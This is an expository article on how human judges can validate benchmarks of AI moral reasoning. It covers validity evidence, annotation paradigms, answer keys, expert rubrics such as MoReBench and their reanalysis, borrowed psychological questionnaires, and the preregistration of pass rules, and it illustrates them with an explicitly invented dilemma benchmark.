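# Human validation of benchmarks for AI moral reasoning

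## What a moral benchmark claims and what human validation must show

A moral benchmark is a set of moral cases with a procedure for scoring an AI system's answers. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers and developers use moral benchmarks to compare models, and readers often take a high score as a sign that they can trust a model with moral questions. Human validation uses human judges to check whether the scores support that conclusion. Most of its concepts come from educational and psychological testing, which has faced the same problem for much longer.

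The running example is an invented benchmark of 200 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma, or item, ends in an act that a model must call acceptable or unacceptable. In one item, Lee has been leaving work an hour early to sit with a sick parent, while recording full hours. The manager asks Dana, a colleague, whether Lee works full days, and Dana says yes. Did Dana act acceptably? Of ten people asked, seven answered "unacceptable" and three "acceptable", so the answer key lists "unacceptable". A model earns one point if its answer matches the key and none otherwise. A model that earns 164 points over the whole set scores 164/200, or 82%.

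A score of 82% could be interpreted to mean that the model agrees with most people about four times in five, that it can tell right from wrong in everyday life, or that it is fit to advise the public. The calculation doesn't establish which interpretation is correct, and evidence for one may provide no support for the others.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of test scores. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies have published jointly since 1966, applies the term to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, as Sireci and Benítez (2023) point out in *Evidence for Test Validation*. Some theorists dispute this definition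 and hold that all that matters is whether a test measures what its makers intend. Sireci and Benítez reply that such evidence is necessary but insufficient, because scores affect people only when someone acts on them. Researchers who study AI benchmarks have adopted the concept, but Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found evidence of validity in only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed.

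Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. A reliable benchmark can still be invalid. Suppose that 160 of the 200 invented keys read "unacceptable" because the cases came from advice columns, where people mostly write in about something that has gone wrong. A one-line program that always prints "unacceptable" will score 80% on every run. This result is perfectly repeatable, but it is worthless as evidence of moral judgment because the program does not process the cases at all. The model's 82% is much less impressive when compared with this score.

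Agreement among annotators (the people who judge items, keys or answers) has the same weakness. If all ten annotators misread a word in the same way, they will agree and the key will still be wrong.

### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. All five carry over to moral benchmarks, some more easily than others.

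Evidence from content comes from comparing the items with what the test is meant to measure. Sireci and Benítez describe a reading test for adult learners in Massachusetts. Teachers rated how well each item measured its objective on a six-point scale. About 73% of the items reached a median rating of 4, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal. If 150 of the 200 invented dilemmas turned on lying, a similar panel would notice that the score mostly measures honesty. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) guards against such gaps with a grid that crosses types of moral concern with the social settings in which they arise, from close relationships outwards.

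Response processes are how answers come about. When researchers interviewed people about a survey question on the importance of family, they found that Spanish respondents had counted the wider family under *familia*, while Dutch respondents had thought of their own household under *gezin*, so the two sets of numbers were not comparable. Interviewing a language model gives much weaker evidence, because the model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the answer, so researchers experiment instead. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tests whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that should make no moral difference. In the invented item, one could rename Dana or move the office to another town. Human judges need the same scrutiny, since a person rating answers for moral quality may be responding to length and polish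 instead.

A benchmark that reports separate scores for honesty, fairness and care needs evidence on its internal structure. Models that do well on some fairness items should also do well on the others, and this correlation should be stronger than the one between fairness and honesty items. A single overall score rests on the stronger assumption that there is one thing to measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It tested nine models in three simulated deployments, including a chemical spill and a sales call with a confused elderly customer, and found that a model's success in one did not predict its success in another. Three scenarios are a small sample, but the result makes an unexplained average look risky.

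Scores should also relate to other measures in the way the theory predicts. Among 178 students who took both the Massachusetts test and a high school equivalency exam, scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 for reading and 0.67 for mathematics, against roughly 0.45 to 0.50 across subjects. A moral benchmark's scores should likewise correlate more strongly with other moral measures than with, say, reading comprehension. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that doing well on one moral test did not always carry over to another. Language models generally did better than lay people on the usual short vignettes, but several did worse than people when the researchers mixed the morally relevant features with irrelevant details.

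Consequences become relevant to validation when somebody acts on the score. A company that offers the 82% model as a moral adviser is implicitly claiming that its customers will be no worse off, and it needs separate evidence for that claim. A bad outcome counts against the interpretation of the score only if it results from a fault in the measurement. If the adviser misleads customers whose views the ten annotators did not share, the answer key is probably at fault. If customers simply dislike taking advice from a machine, the company may have a reason to withdraw the product, but the interpretation of the score does not change.

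Researchers can study a benchmark's internal structure from the models' answers alone, but they need input from people to assess its content or make any comparison with what people think. Sireci and Benítez do not require all five kinds of evidence in every case, but they repeat a warning that researchers without a plan tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

### Descriptive and normative claims

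The type of claim a benchmark makes determines which people to ask and what to ask them. A descriptive claim is that a model's answers match the judgments of some group of people. A normative claim is that the model reasons well about moral questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) makes the descriptive claim that, on real-life dilemmas, models matched human judgments where people largely agreed but failed to capture the spread of opinion where they did not. This finding would hold even if the people were mistaken, because it is about how closely the models' answers resemble theirs.

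Benchmark authors often leave unclear what type of claim they are making. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 datasets and separated normative ones, which adopt principles for a model to follow, from descriptive ones, which take recorded human judgment as the baseline. Eight datasets came with no theoretical basis, and in three cases the researchers could not tell whether the data were normative or descriptive.

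Human ratings directly measure what a descriptive claim is about. If 700 of 1,000 suitably chosen adults call Dana's answer unacceptable, then "unacceptable" is the correct label for a claim about what most such adults think. For a normative claim, the same 700 judgments are fallible evidence, because the people who made them may share a prejudice or have overlooked a consideration that the other 300 noticed. Increasing the number of judges from ten to 1,000 narrows the margin of error around 70% but doesn't help establish whether Dana did wrong.

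Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to trust a majority. If judges err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. When each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. But when each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. On a contested dilemma, nobody knows beforehand whether people do better than chance, and people who grew up with the same customs are unlikely to err independently. A majority vote therefore cannot settle a normative claim by itself. Someone must first argue that the theorem's conditions hold, which will be easier for gratuitous cruelty than for Dana's small lie. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty: most studies compare models with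 a "ground truth", but reasonable moral pluralism may mean that there is none.

Human judges can still help validate normative claims by checking whether a case omits a fact on which the verdict depends, whether a model's reason bears on the act, and whether a conclusion follows from a principle. Their preferences are much weaker evidence. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, the philosopher Joshua May cites studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column. Some researchers concluded that the models have moral expertise. May objects that the word "expertise" presumes a capacity for which no tests yet exist.

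### Recording views or applying a standard

The two types of claim call for different instructions to annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which requires them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. For the invented item, descriptive annotators would say whether they personally find Dana's answer acceptable. Prescriptive annotators would receive a rule, for example that a false statement to a supervisor is unacceptable unless it prevents serious harm, and would judge whether Dana broke it.

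In an experiment on hate speech, Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. The table gives each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
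|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but kappa was only 0.20 because one label was much more common than the other. Annotators who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about two thirds of the time. Giving the third group only a definition did not increase agreement, and its members disagreed over much the same posts as the people who gave their personal feelings.

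Under prescriptive annotation, low agreement is a problem to fix, since either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Under descriptive annotation, it may simply show that people think differently, and a majority vote then discards what the researchers set out to collect. The invented authors made this mistake when they asked ten people for their own views and then scored models as though the three who dissented were wrong. Röttger and colleagues call such datasets an undesirable middle ground, because they neither record the range of beliefs nor encode one belief consistently.

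The 93.7% agreement under guidelines shows that people can apply a written standard consistently to hateful posts, but they might apply a bad standard just as consistently. Dilemmas like Dana's may also be harder to settle with guidelines than Twitter posts are. Prescriptive annotation can support the claim that a model follows a given standard, but a normative claim also needs an argument that the standard is a good one.

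### Performance and competence

Even a well-defended standard does not establish how a model arrives at its answers. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities that includes May, addressed this problem in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter's summary, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might answer "unacceptable" in Dana's case because the lie deceives the manager, or because its training text contained many similar stories with the same ending, and it would score one point either way. Libert and colleagues report that Haas calls this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

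To tell competence from imitation, Haas and colleagues propose asking models questions they have not met before and testing the same scenario repeatedly in different wordings and formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. They also propose varying the details of a scenario. A lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday, and a competent model's judgment should change only in response to the first detail. Kilov and colleagues also assess more than the verdict. They give separate scores for skills such as identifying the relevant features of a case and weighing them, and they use professional philosophers as a point of comparison. *Position* (2026) argues that evaluators have made progress on assessing whether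 models reflect human moral priorities, but much less on assessing whether models can work out what those priorities entail in practice.

Libert and colleagues try to do without a human baseline. Among other things, they test whether a model's decisions stay the same when only the wording of a scenario changes, and they found that paraphrase alone could shift the rate of a decision by up to 99 percentage points. A failure that large is evident without a panel of human judges. Passing would prove less, because a model can be consistently wrong, so Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a floor. The method also assumes that the paraphrases preserve every morally relevant feature of the original, which people would have to check.

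### The human validity gate

A human validity gate is a human study, with a pass rule set in advance, that a benchmark must pass before anyone interprets its scores as claimed. The term is not standard, but the parts of such a gate are familiar. For example, the Massachusetts reading test had a threshold for each item and a consequence for items below it.

Routine annotation is a step in building a benchmark: ten people judge Dana's case, and their answers become the key. A gate puts the finished benchmark to the test, and it can fail. For the invented benchmark it might look like this:

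- The authors state their claim, which is that the score gives the share of everyday dilemmas on which a model agrees with most adults in Canada.
- They name the target population, the people whose judgments the benchmark is supposed to represent. Here it is adults living in Canada, and "people in general" would not do.
- They fix a pass rule before they collect any ratings, for instance that the majority in a fresh sample must agree with at least 180 of the 200 keys. Preregistration, a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards, holds them to it.
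- They publish the result whichever way it falls.
- They accept a consequence. If only 171 keys match, they repair the benchmark and test it again, or they withdraw the claim.

A gate can give a yes or a no even though validity comes in degrees. Sireci and Benítez grant that no body of evidence ever proves validity outright, but they also hold, with the *Standards*, that at some point the evidence permits a summary judgment. A gate fixes that point before anyone has an interest in moving it. The authors still have to defend their choice of 180 as the threshold.

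Passing validation supports only the benchmark's stated claim. If the invented benchmark passes as a record of what most Canadian adults think, its developers can report that a model agrees with that majority on 82% of the items, but not that the model reasons well about them. To claim that, they would need a second validation, with a moral standard they are prepared to defend and judges who examine the model's reasons as well as its verdicts.

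## What people are asked to check: items, answer keys and rubrics

A model can lose points on a moral benchmark because of flaws in the benchmark itself. The case may be confusing, or the answer key may be wrong. Where models answer in prose, the rubric (the list of criteria for marking the answer) may be flawed. Annotators need a different question to check each of these. They should start with the case, because there is no point in checking the answer to a case that people read in different ways.

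### Items

An item has to be clear and pose the moral conflict its authors intended. To test whether Dana's case is clear, researchers could ask annotators to retell it before they judge it. If four out of ten believe that the manager already knew about the sick parent, they are judging a different act from the other six. To test the conflict, researchers could ask for reasons for and against Dana's answer. The intended conflict in this invented case is between honesty and loyalty to a colleague. If annotators mostly write about whether employers should give carers time off, the item measures opinions about employment policy. Annotators should answer before they see the key or the intended conflict, because people who know the expected answer tend to reach it.

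Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They were studying whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their decision or one that shares their reasons, so they needed dilemmas in which two known values favour different options. In one, the writer must choose between going to a best friend's thirtieth birthday party and staying home to prepare for a big presentation at work on Monday. Going to the party is meant to express benevolence, and staying home is meant to express achievement, both basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. If readers connect the options with other values, the dilemma is useless for the study, even if it is realistic.

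Forty-two annotators went through the material in a fixed order. They first saw each dilemma without advice and answered three questions: what they would do themselves, which option a person guided by each of the two values would tend to pick, and whether both options were reasonable. They then judged the advice. They finished with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a 21-item measure of Schwartz's values, which Park and colleagues put last so that it would not influence the earlier answers.

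The question about options and values tests the intended conflict directly, and the question about reasonableness identifies cases with only one defensible answer. The questionnaire tests the conflict indirectly. If the party dilemma sets benevolence against achievement, annotators who score higher on benevolence should choose the party more often. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because one value can motivate different actions, as Park and colleagues point out. The samples are also small. Each annotator saw one of three blocks, so about 14 people judged each dilemma, and with 14 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the dilemmas would make the test stronger, but it would no longer show which dilemma was flawed.

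Park and colleagues report results of this check only for the advice. Annotators recovered the intended value in 94% of the replies and the recommended option in 98%. Park and colleagues also report 92% and 88% for the two types of reply, which cannot average 94%, so at least one of these figures needs correcting or explaining. They give no figures for the three questions about the dilemmas or for how well the questionnaire predicted choices, which are the results that would validate the items.

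In the human check, annotators compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, and they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had rated every such pair in the eight dilemmas of the final study at 4 or 5. In that study, 121 participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option (40% of choices). They showed no detectable preference between two advisers that recommended the same option for different reasons. Perhaps people care less about reasons once they like the recommendation, or perhaps the participants didn't notice the difference. The model's ratings alone would have given no cause to suspect the second explanation.

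Models also filtered the dilemmas before people saw them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 screened 200 everyday dilemmas from an existing benchmark, and only the 18 in which both found the same clear conflict between opposed values were kept. Further automated checks and selection left 11 for the annotators. This saves a lot of human time, but annotators could only catch bad dilemmas that the models had passed, not restore good ones that the models had rejected. Even in the party dilemma, GPT-4.1-mini rated the two options only "partly" opposed, presumably because a person can go to the party for an hour and still prepare. Asking annotators "Could the person do both?" would take little time and would expose many false dilemmas.

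### Borrowed human baselines

Benchmark authors can save money by reusing judgments that others have collected. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reuses 20 published dilemmas for which an earlier study had reported how often people chose each option. Huang kept the exact text of 19 and verified this by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text with that of the original. The twentieth, about an endowment, originally involved a failure to act, but in Huang's version the protagonist has to sign a board resolution. The only available human reference value was for the original version, so Huang removed it from the rewritten dilemma.

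Dropping the old number was right, even though the plot had hardly changed and keeping the number would have filled a gap in the table. People often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, so the rewrite changed the kind of detail that affects moral judgments. Similarly, if the invented authors edited Dana's case so that Dana volunteered the lie without being asked, they couldn't reuse the seven "unacceptable" and three "acceptable" answers, because those people judged the old version.

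A human baseline also depends on the question asked about the case, the answers offered and the people who responded. Huang kept the stories of the other 19 dilemmas but reworded the final question in most versions, and so used the human figures as context rather than as a target for the models. Authors who want to use a borrowed figure as an answer key should either reproduce the whole original item, including the question, or collect new ratings. They should also check whether the original respondents belong to the population their claim is about.

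### Answer keys

People checking an answer key need to establish whether it gives the answer, or the spread of answers, that the claim requires. Suppose the invented authors claim that a model agrees with most Canadian adults. They need to know only which answer the majority gives, and they should find out by asking new people for their own judgment without showing them the key. Ten people are too few, because if the population were evenly split on Dana's case, a sample of ten would still divide 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. If the authors claim instead that a model reflects the range of opinion, the key has to be a distribution, such as 70% to 30%, and a model that always answers "unacceptable" is wrong by 30 percentage points. If they claim that a model applies a particular moral rule, annotators have to check whether the listed answer follows from the rule.

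None of these keys records reasons. Two people may both call Dana's answer unacceptable, one because it deceives the manager and the other because colleagues have to cover for Lee. If Lee makes up the missing hours at night, the second person may change their verdict, but the first will not. When a key records only "unacceptable", this difference shows up only if the case is changed.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with people and models. The researchers took 500 items from ETHICS, an older and widely used moral benchmark, with 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, utilitarian comparisons and virtues. They chose items that seemed to depend on a moral consideration and avoided those a reader could settle from a factual detail or a giveaway word. Three annotators from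 a pool of five judged each item and gave reasons, and seven language models did the same under matching instructions. For commonsense items, annotators and models that judged an act wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and gratitude.

On verdicts, the three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the annotators' majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. This similarity does not show that the models judge like typical annotators, because the models were compared with a majority vote, which is steadier than any single person, while the annotators were compared with one another in pairs. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88.1% pairwise agreement implies that about 18% of the items, or roughly 90 of the 500, split two to one.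 The answer key for each of these items depends on a single vote, and a model marked wrong on one of them gave the same answer as one of the three annotators. Machidon and colleagues call the majority label a pragmatic comparison point and do not treat it as moral truth.

The reasons matched much less well. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap in principles as the number two judges share divided by the number either of them chose. If one chooses harm and truthfulness and the other chooses truthfulness and justice, they share one of three, an overlap of 0.33. Where judges could pick only one reason, the figure is the rate of agreement.

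| Reasons given | Among people | Between people and models | Among the three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, items on excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Status of the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason for a justice verdict (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People and models agree less on reasons than people do among themselves, but the gap is under 0.10 in every row. Most of the low overlap is also found between people, since two annotators who judge the same commonsense item share well under half of their principles. The study's title is a fair warning about what matching verdicts can prove. But the models resemble one another far more than people do, so if anything, the models have a common way of reasoning, rather than departing from a common human one.

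A benchmark that claims to test reasons therefore needs human data on reasons, and that data will rarely give one correct reason per item. If the answer key listed "truthfulness" as the reason for Dana's case, many thoughtful people's answers would be scored as wrong. Even with such data, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons a judge states may not be what produced the verdict.

### Rubrics

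Some benchmarks score the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the verdict is correct. Annotators must then check whether the rubric's criteria are relevant to the case, cover everything important, and are fair to a good answer that reaches a different conclusion. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to write such rubrics by hand, with 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios.

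In 58.6% of the scenarios a person asks an AI for advice, and in the rest the AI has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the rubrics. About 64% had a doctorate, and the others had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. Each rubric needed at least 20 criteria and had 23 on average. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to the scenario and limited to one aspect of the answer, and the set had to cover every important consideration without overlap.

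The experts sorted their criteria into five groups. The largest, with 39% of the criteria, is about identifying the relevant considerations. The others cover how well the answer integrates those considerations (24%), how helpful the outcome is (16%), how clear the reasoning is (13%) and whether the advice avoids harm (8%). Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An invented rubric for Dana's case might give +3 for recognising that Dana deceives the manager, +2 for considering the needs of the sick parent, +1 for suggesting that Lee ask for shorter hours, and −3 for advising anyone to falsify time sheets. An answer that misses only the suggestion about hours earns 8 of the 9 available points (89%), including 3 for avoiding the bad advice.

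A second expert with a record of writing good rubrics reviewed each rubric and could add or edit criteria. The research team then reviewed it again. This is more careful than the review most benchmarks receive, and it should catch irrelevant criteria and obvious gaps. But a reviewer who starts from a colleague's draft will tend to accept its outline, so the second expert's approval doesn't show whether they would have written a similar rubric on their own. Testing that would require pairs of experts to write rubrics independently for at least a sample of the scenarios.

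Chiu and colleagues separately tested whether the rubrics were fair, using 30 scenarios. One group of experts wrote a high-quality argument of around 500 words for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. An automated scorer marked both sets against the rubrics. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and Chiu and colleagues concluded that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

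The design cannot show that the rubrics are fair. Suppose every rubric gave one of the two conclusions an unfair advantage of 0.20. Because chance decided which group argued for which conclusion, each group would argue for the favoured side about half the time, and the two averages would still be about equal. The comparison shows that the two groups wrote about equally well. To detect unfair rubrics, one would have to measure the score gap between the two arguments within each scenario and compare it with the gap between two good arguments for the same conclusion. The first measurement would take almost no work, because the 60 arguments it needs already exist.

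Experts who tried to write a good answer scored a little over 0.5, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Either good answers in 500 words leave out much that matters, or the rubrics include criteria that a good answer does not need to meet.

### A reanalysis of the MoReBench rubrics

Models also scored well below full marks on MoReBench, meeting fewer than half of the criteria for integrating moral considerations. Many readers took such results as evidence that language models reason poorly about ethics. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that much of the shortfall is due to flaws in the rubrics and in the comparison.

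The experts had to list everything that a good answer might consider, while the models had to write one answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task. On a sample of 100 scenarios, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, respectively. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68.2% and 71.9%. The omission of a consideration from an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot identify it.

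Zhu and Lazar next looked for considerations that only the experts or only the models had listed. In one scenario, a music journalist must decide whether to write a feature on a band after allegations against its singer. Only the human rubric mentioned that the other band members may be blameless, and only the model's mentioned that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias the decision. Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the experts, a ratio of 2.26.

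The ratio overstates the models' advantage, because some models wrote longer lists. In a sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, compared with about 23 for the experts, and had the highest ratio, 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the experts and had a ratio of 1.63. Nearly half of the criteria unique to the models concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts contributed slightly more unique criteria than the models (917 compared with 878).

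Zhu and Lazar's most damaging finding is that MoReBench's criteria can be worded too narrowly. Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include and should not follow one particular line of argument. But in a scenario about declining medication, one expert's criterion required the answer to explain that declining it leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. A thoughtful answer could easily discuss the treatment without making that point. In Zhu and Lazar's version, the answer must address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effects on treatment options and future care.

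They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios against this generality rule and rewrite those that failed, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the rewrites. This changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When they scored the same answers again, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Language models produced the 44% figure, and Zhu and Lazar report no check of it by people. They compared three model judges on 100 scenarios. GPT-5.4 failed 47.9% of the human criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 43.4% and Kimi K2.5 failed 29.9%. All three agreed on failing a criterion in only 23.8% of cases. The estimated share of defective criteria therefore ranges from about a quarter, if all three judges must agree, to almost half with the strictest judge. The comparison between human and model criteria is more robust, since all three judges failed the human ones more often, but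 language models may prefer criteria written in a language model's style.

Capture rates of up to 89% need the same caution. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the human content. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify most moral considerations, but it could equally mean that the measure is lenient. The judge searched a list of 20 or more criteria for any that made the same point, and a vague criterion about considering everyone affected will match a great deal. When Zhu and Lazar instead measured similarity with text embeddings, which represent sentences as numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, only 53.5% of the human concepts had a close match in the models' rubrics. They warn, correctly, that embeddings miss some real matches. It would help to check how much of the human content a rubric written for a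 different scenario appears to capture. If that rubric appeared to capture 50%, the 89% would be much less impressive.

The 18.4-point gain was to be expected, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Among the five models that Zhu and Lazar examined in detail, success on the rewritten criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. The rewritten rubrics may be fairer, but criteria that almost every answer meets do little to separate good answers from mediocre ones. The original rubrics may not have separated them well either, since Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4 both before and after the rewriting.

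People have to judge whether a specific criterion is unfair or perceptive. Many good answers might omit the point about the blameless band members, yet a careful moral reasoner would notice it. Moral philosophers who do not know who wrote each criterion could judge a random sample of the flagged ones. Under the generality rule, a criterion should describe something most good responses would include. Researchers can also test this without asking for anyone's opinion of the criteria, by collecting good responses from experts and counting how many include it. They could start with the 60 expert arguments from the fairness test.

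Zhu and Lazar show that a MoReBench score of 70% is not reliable evidence of poor moral reasoning, and this doesn't depend on the exact share of defective criteria. It is less clear that the models reason well because, as Zhu and Lazar concede, rubrics of this kind cannot test whether an argument is logically sound or whether its recommendation follows from the considerations it lists. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, since the three highest-scoring models were the same before and after the rewriting.

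### Questionnaires borrowed from psychology

Some researchers give models a questionnaire that psychologists have already validated instead of writing new items. The two most obvious candidates are the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and the Portrait Values Questionnaire that Park and colleagues used. For both, years of evidence from people support interpretations such as "this person puts benevolence above achievement", but that evidence doesn't by itself support the same interpretation of a model's answers.

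Each item of the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar that person is to them. A human respondent can think of past choices, friends and regrets, but it is unclear what a model's rating refers to. The questionnaire and its scoring instructions may also have been in the model's training text. The evidence on the questionnaire's internal structure doesn't apply to a model either. It rests on correlations between items, which describe differences between many people, and a thousand answers from one model can't replace answers from a thousand respondents.

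Models may also respond to the form of a question in ways that researchers studying people never had to consider. Huang put the 20 dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, for about 1.35 million trials, and independently varied the wording, the order of the options and the answer labels. Every configuration showed at least one effect of the answer format. The largest was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode switched off. When "yes" was printed first, its support for the same action was about 91 percentage points lower if supporting it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Most of this difference came from the word itself and the rest from its position on the page. People are also sensitive to wording and order, and questionnaire designers have methods to compensate, but they developed those methods by studying people.

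A correction found with one wording may not work with another. When Huang switched a single verb between "approve" and "oppose", GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning effort appeared to lean towards an affirmative verdict whatever the labels, by 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the whole question changed instead, the estimates fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and were no longer distinguishable from zero.

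Some of Huang's results are encouraging for questionnaires, many of which use graded scales. When models rated how acceptable each course of action was in the study's dilemmas, their answers stayed fairly stable across different scales and wordings. These ratings also correlated strongly with the models' free-text decisions (a median of 0.87). Such evidence of consistency has to come from testing the models themselves, and Huang cautions that coherent answers do not establish moral competence.

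People can still help validate a questionnaire for models. Researchers could record a model's scores for benevolence and achievement, collect its advice on dilemmas such as the birthday party, and ask annotators who have not seen the scores which of the values the advice favors most. Park and colleagues' annotators could make this judgment reliably for single replies. If models with higher benevolence scores do not give more benevolent advice, the scores do not measure what they measure in people.

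## Fixing the pass rule before the ratings are collected

Suppose researchers run the gate on the invented benchmark, and the majority of a fresh sample agrees with 171 of the 200 keys. Their rule required 180. They reread the 29 mismatches, conclude that ten of those dilemmas were badly worded, and drop them. Now 171 of 190 keys match. That is 90%, the same proportion as 180 out of 200, so the benchmark passes. The ten dilemmas may well have been badly worded, but the researchers looked for bad wording only among the mismatches, and they might have found just as much among the other 171.

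P-hacking is adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Researchers can adjust a pass rule in the same way until the benchmark passes, often without noticing, even if the rule involves no significance test.

### Choices that can change the verdict

Besides dropping items, the authors have several other ways to turn a fail into a pass:

- They can exclude annotators. Some people do answer carelessly, but if the authors identify them by how often they disagree with everyone else, they are removing dissenters, and agreement among the rest is bound to rise.
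- They can decide how to count ties and "unclear" answers. Suppose 20 people judge an item. Nine choose the key, seven choose the other answer and four say the case is unclear. The key has the support of nine people out of 20, which is not a majority, or of nine out of 16, which is.
- They can keep recruiting. Authors who check the results after every few annotators and stop as soon as the benchmark passes give it many chances to pass.
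- They can move the threshold. With 171 matches the benchmark fails at 90% and passes at 85%, and either figure would look reasonable in print.
- They can choose the measure of agreement.

Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of measure. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a language model 100 requests, each to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests again at least a day later. The complete ranking was the same in 78 cases and the top candidate in 95, while 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons kept the same order. Zhu and Zhang had required in advance that 99% of the complete rankings match, so the model failed. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have used either of the other two figures to call the model nearly stable.

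### What a preregistration contains

A preregistration rules out these adjustments only if it is specific. Registries such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework store a plan with a time stamp. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapted the AsPredicted form to experiments with language models. Their template asks for the exact formula behind the main result, a definition of an invalid answer, and the rate of invalid answers at which the researchers will abandon a model. A human validity gate needs the same precision about people. The invented authors might register this:

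| What to fix | Entry for the invented benchmark |
|---|---|
| Claim | The score gives the share of everyday dilemmas on which a model agrees with most adults in Canada. |
| Items | The 200 dilemmas and keys, in a file that nobody may edit after registration. No item may be dropped. |
| Annotators | 400 adults living in Canada, each judging ten items, so that 20 people judge every item. Recruitment stops at 400 complete responses. |
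| Question | "Did this person act acceptably?", with the answers "acceptable", "unacceptable" and "unclear". Annotators see neither the key nor any model's answer. |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails one of two questions with an obvious answer. The authors replace these people before looking at any moral judgments. |
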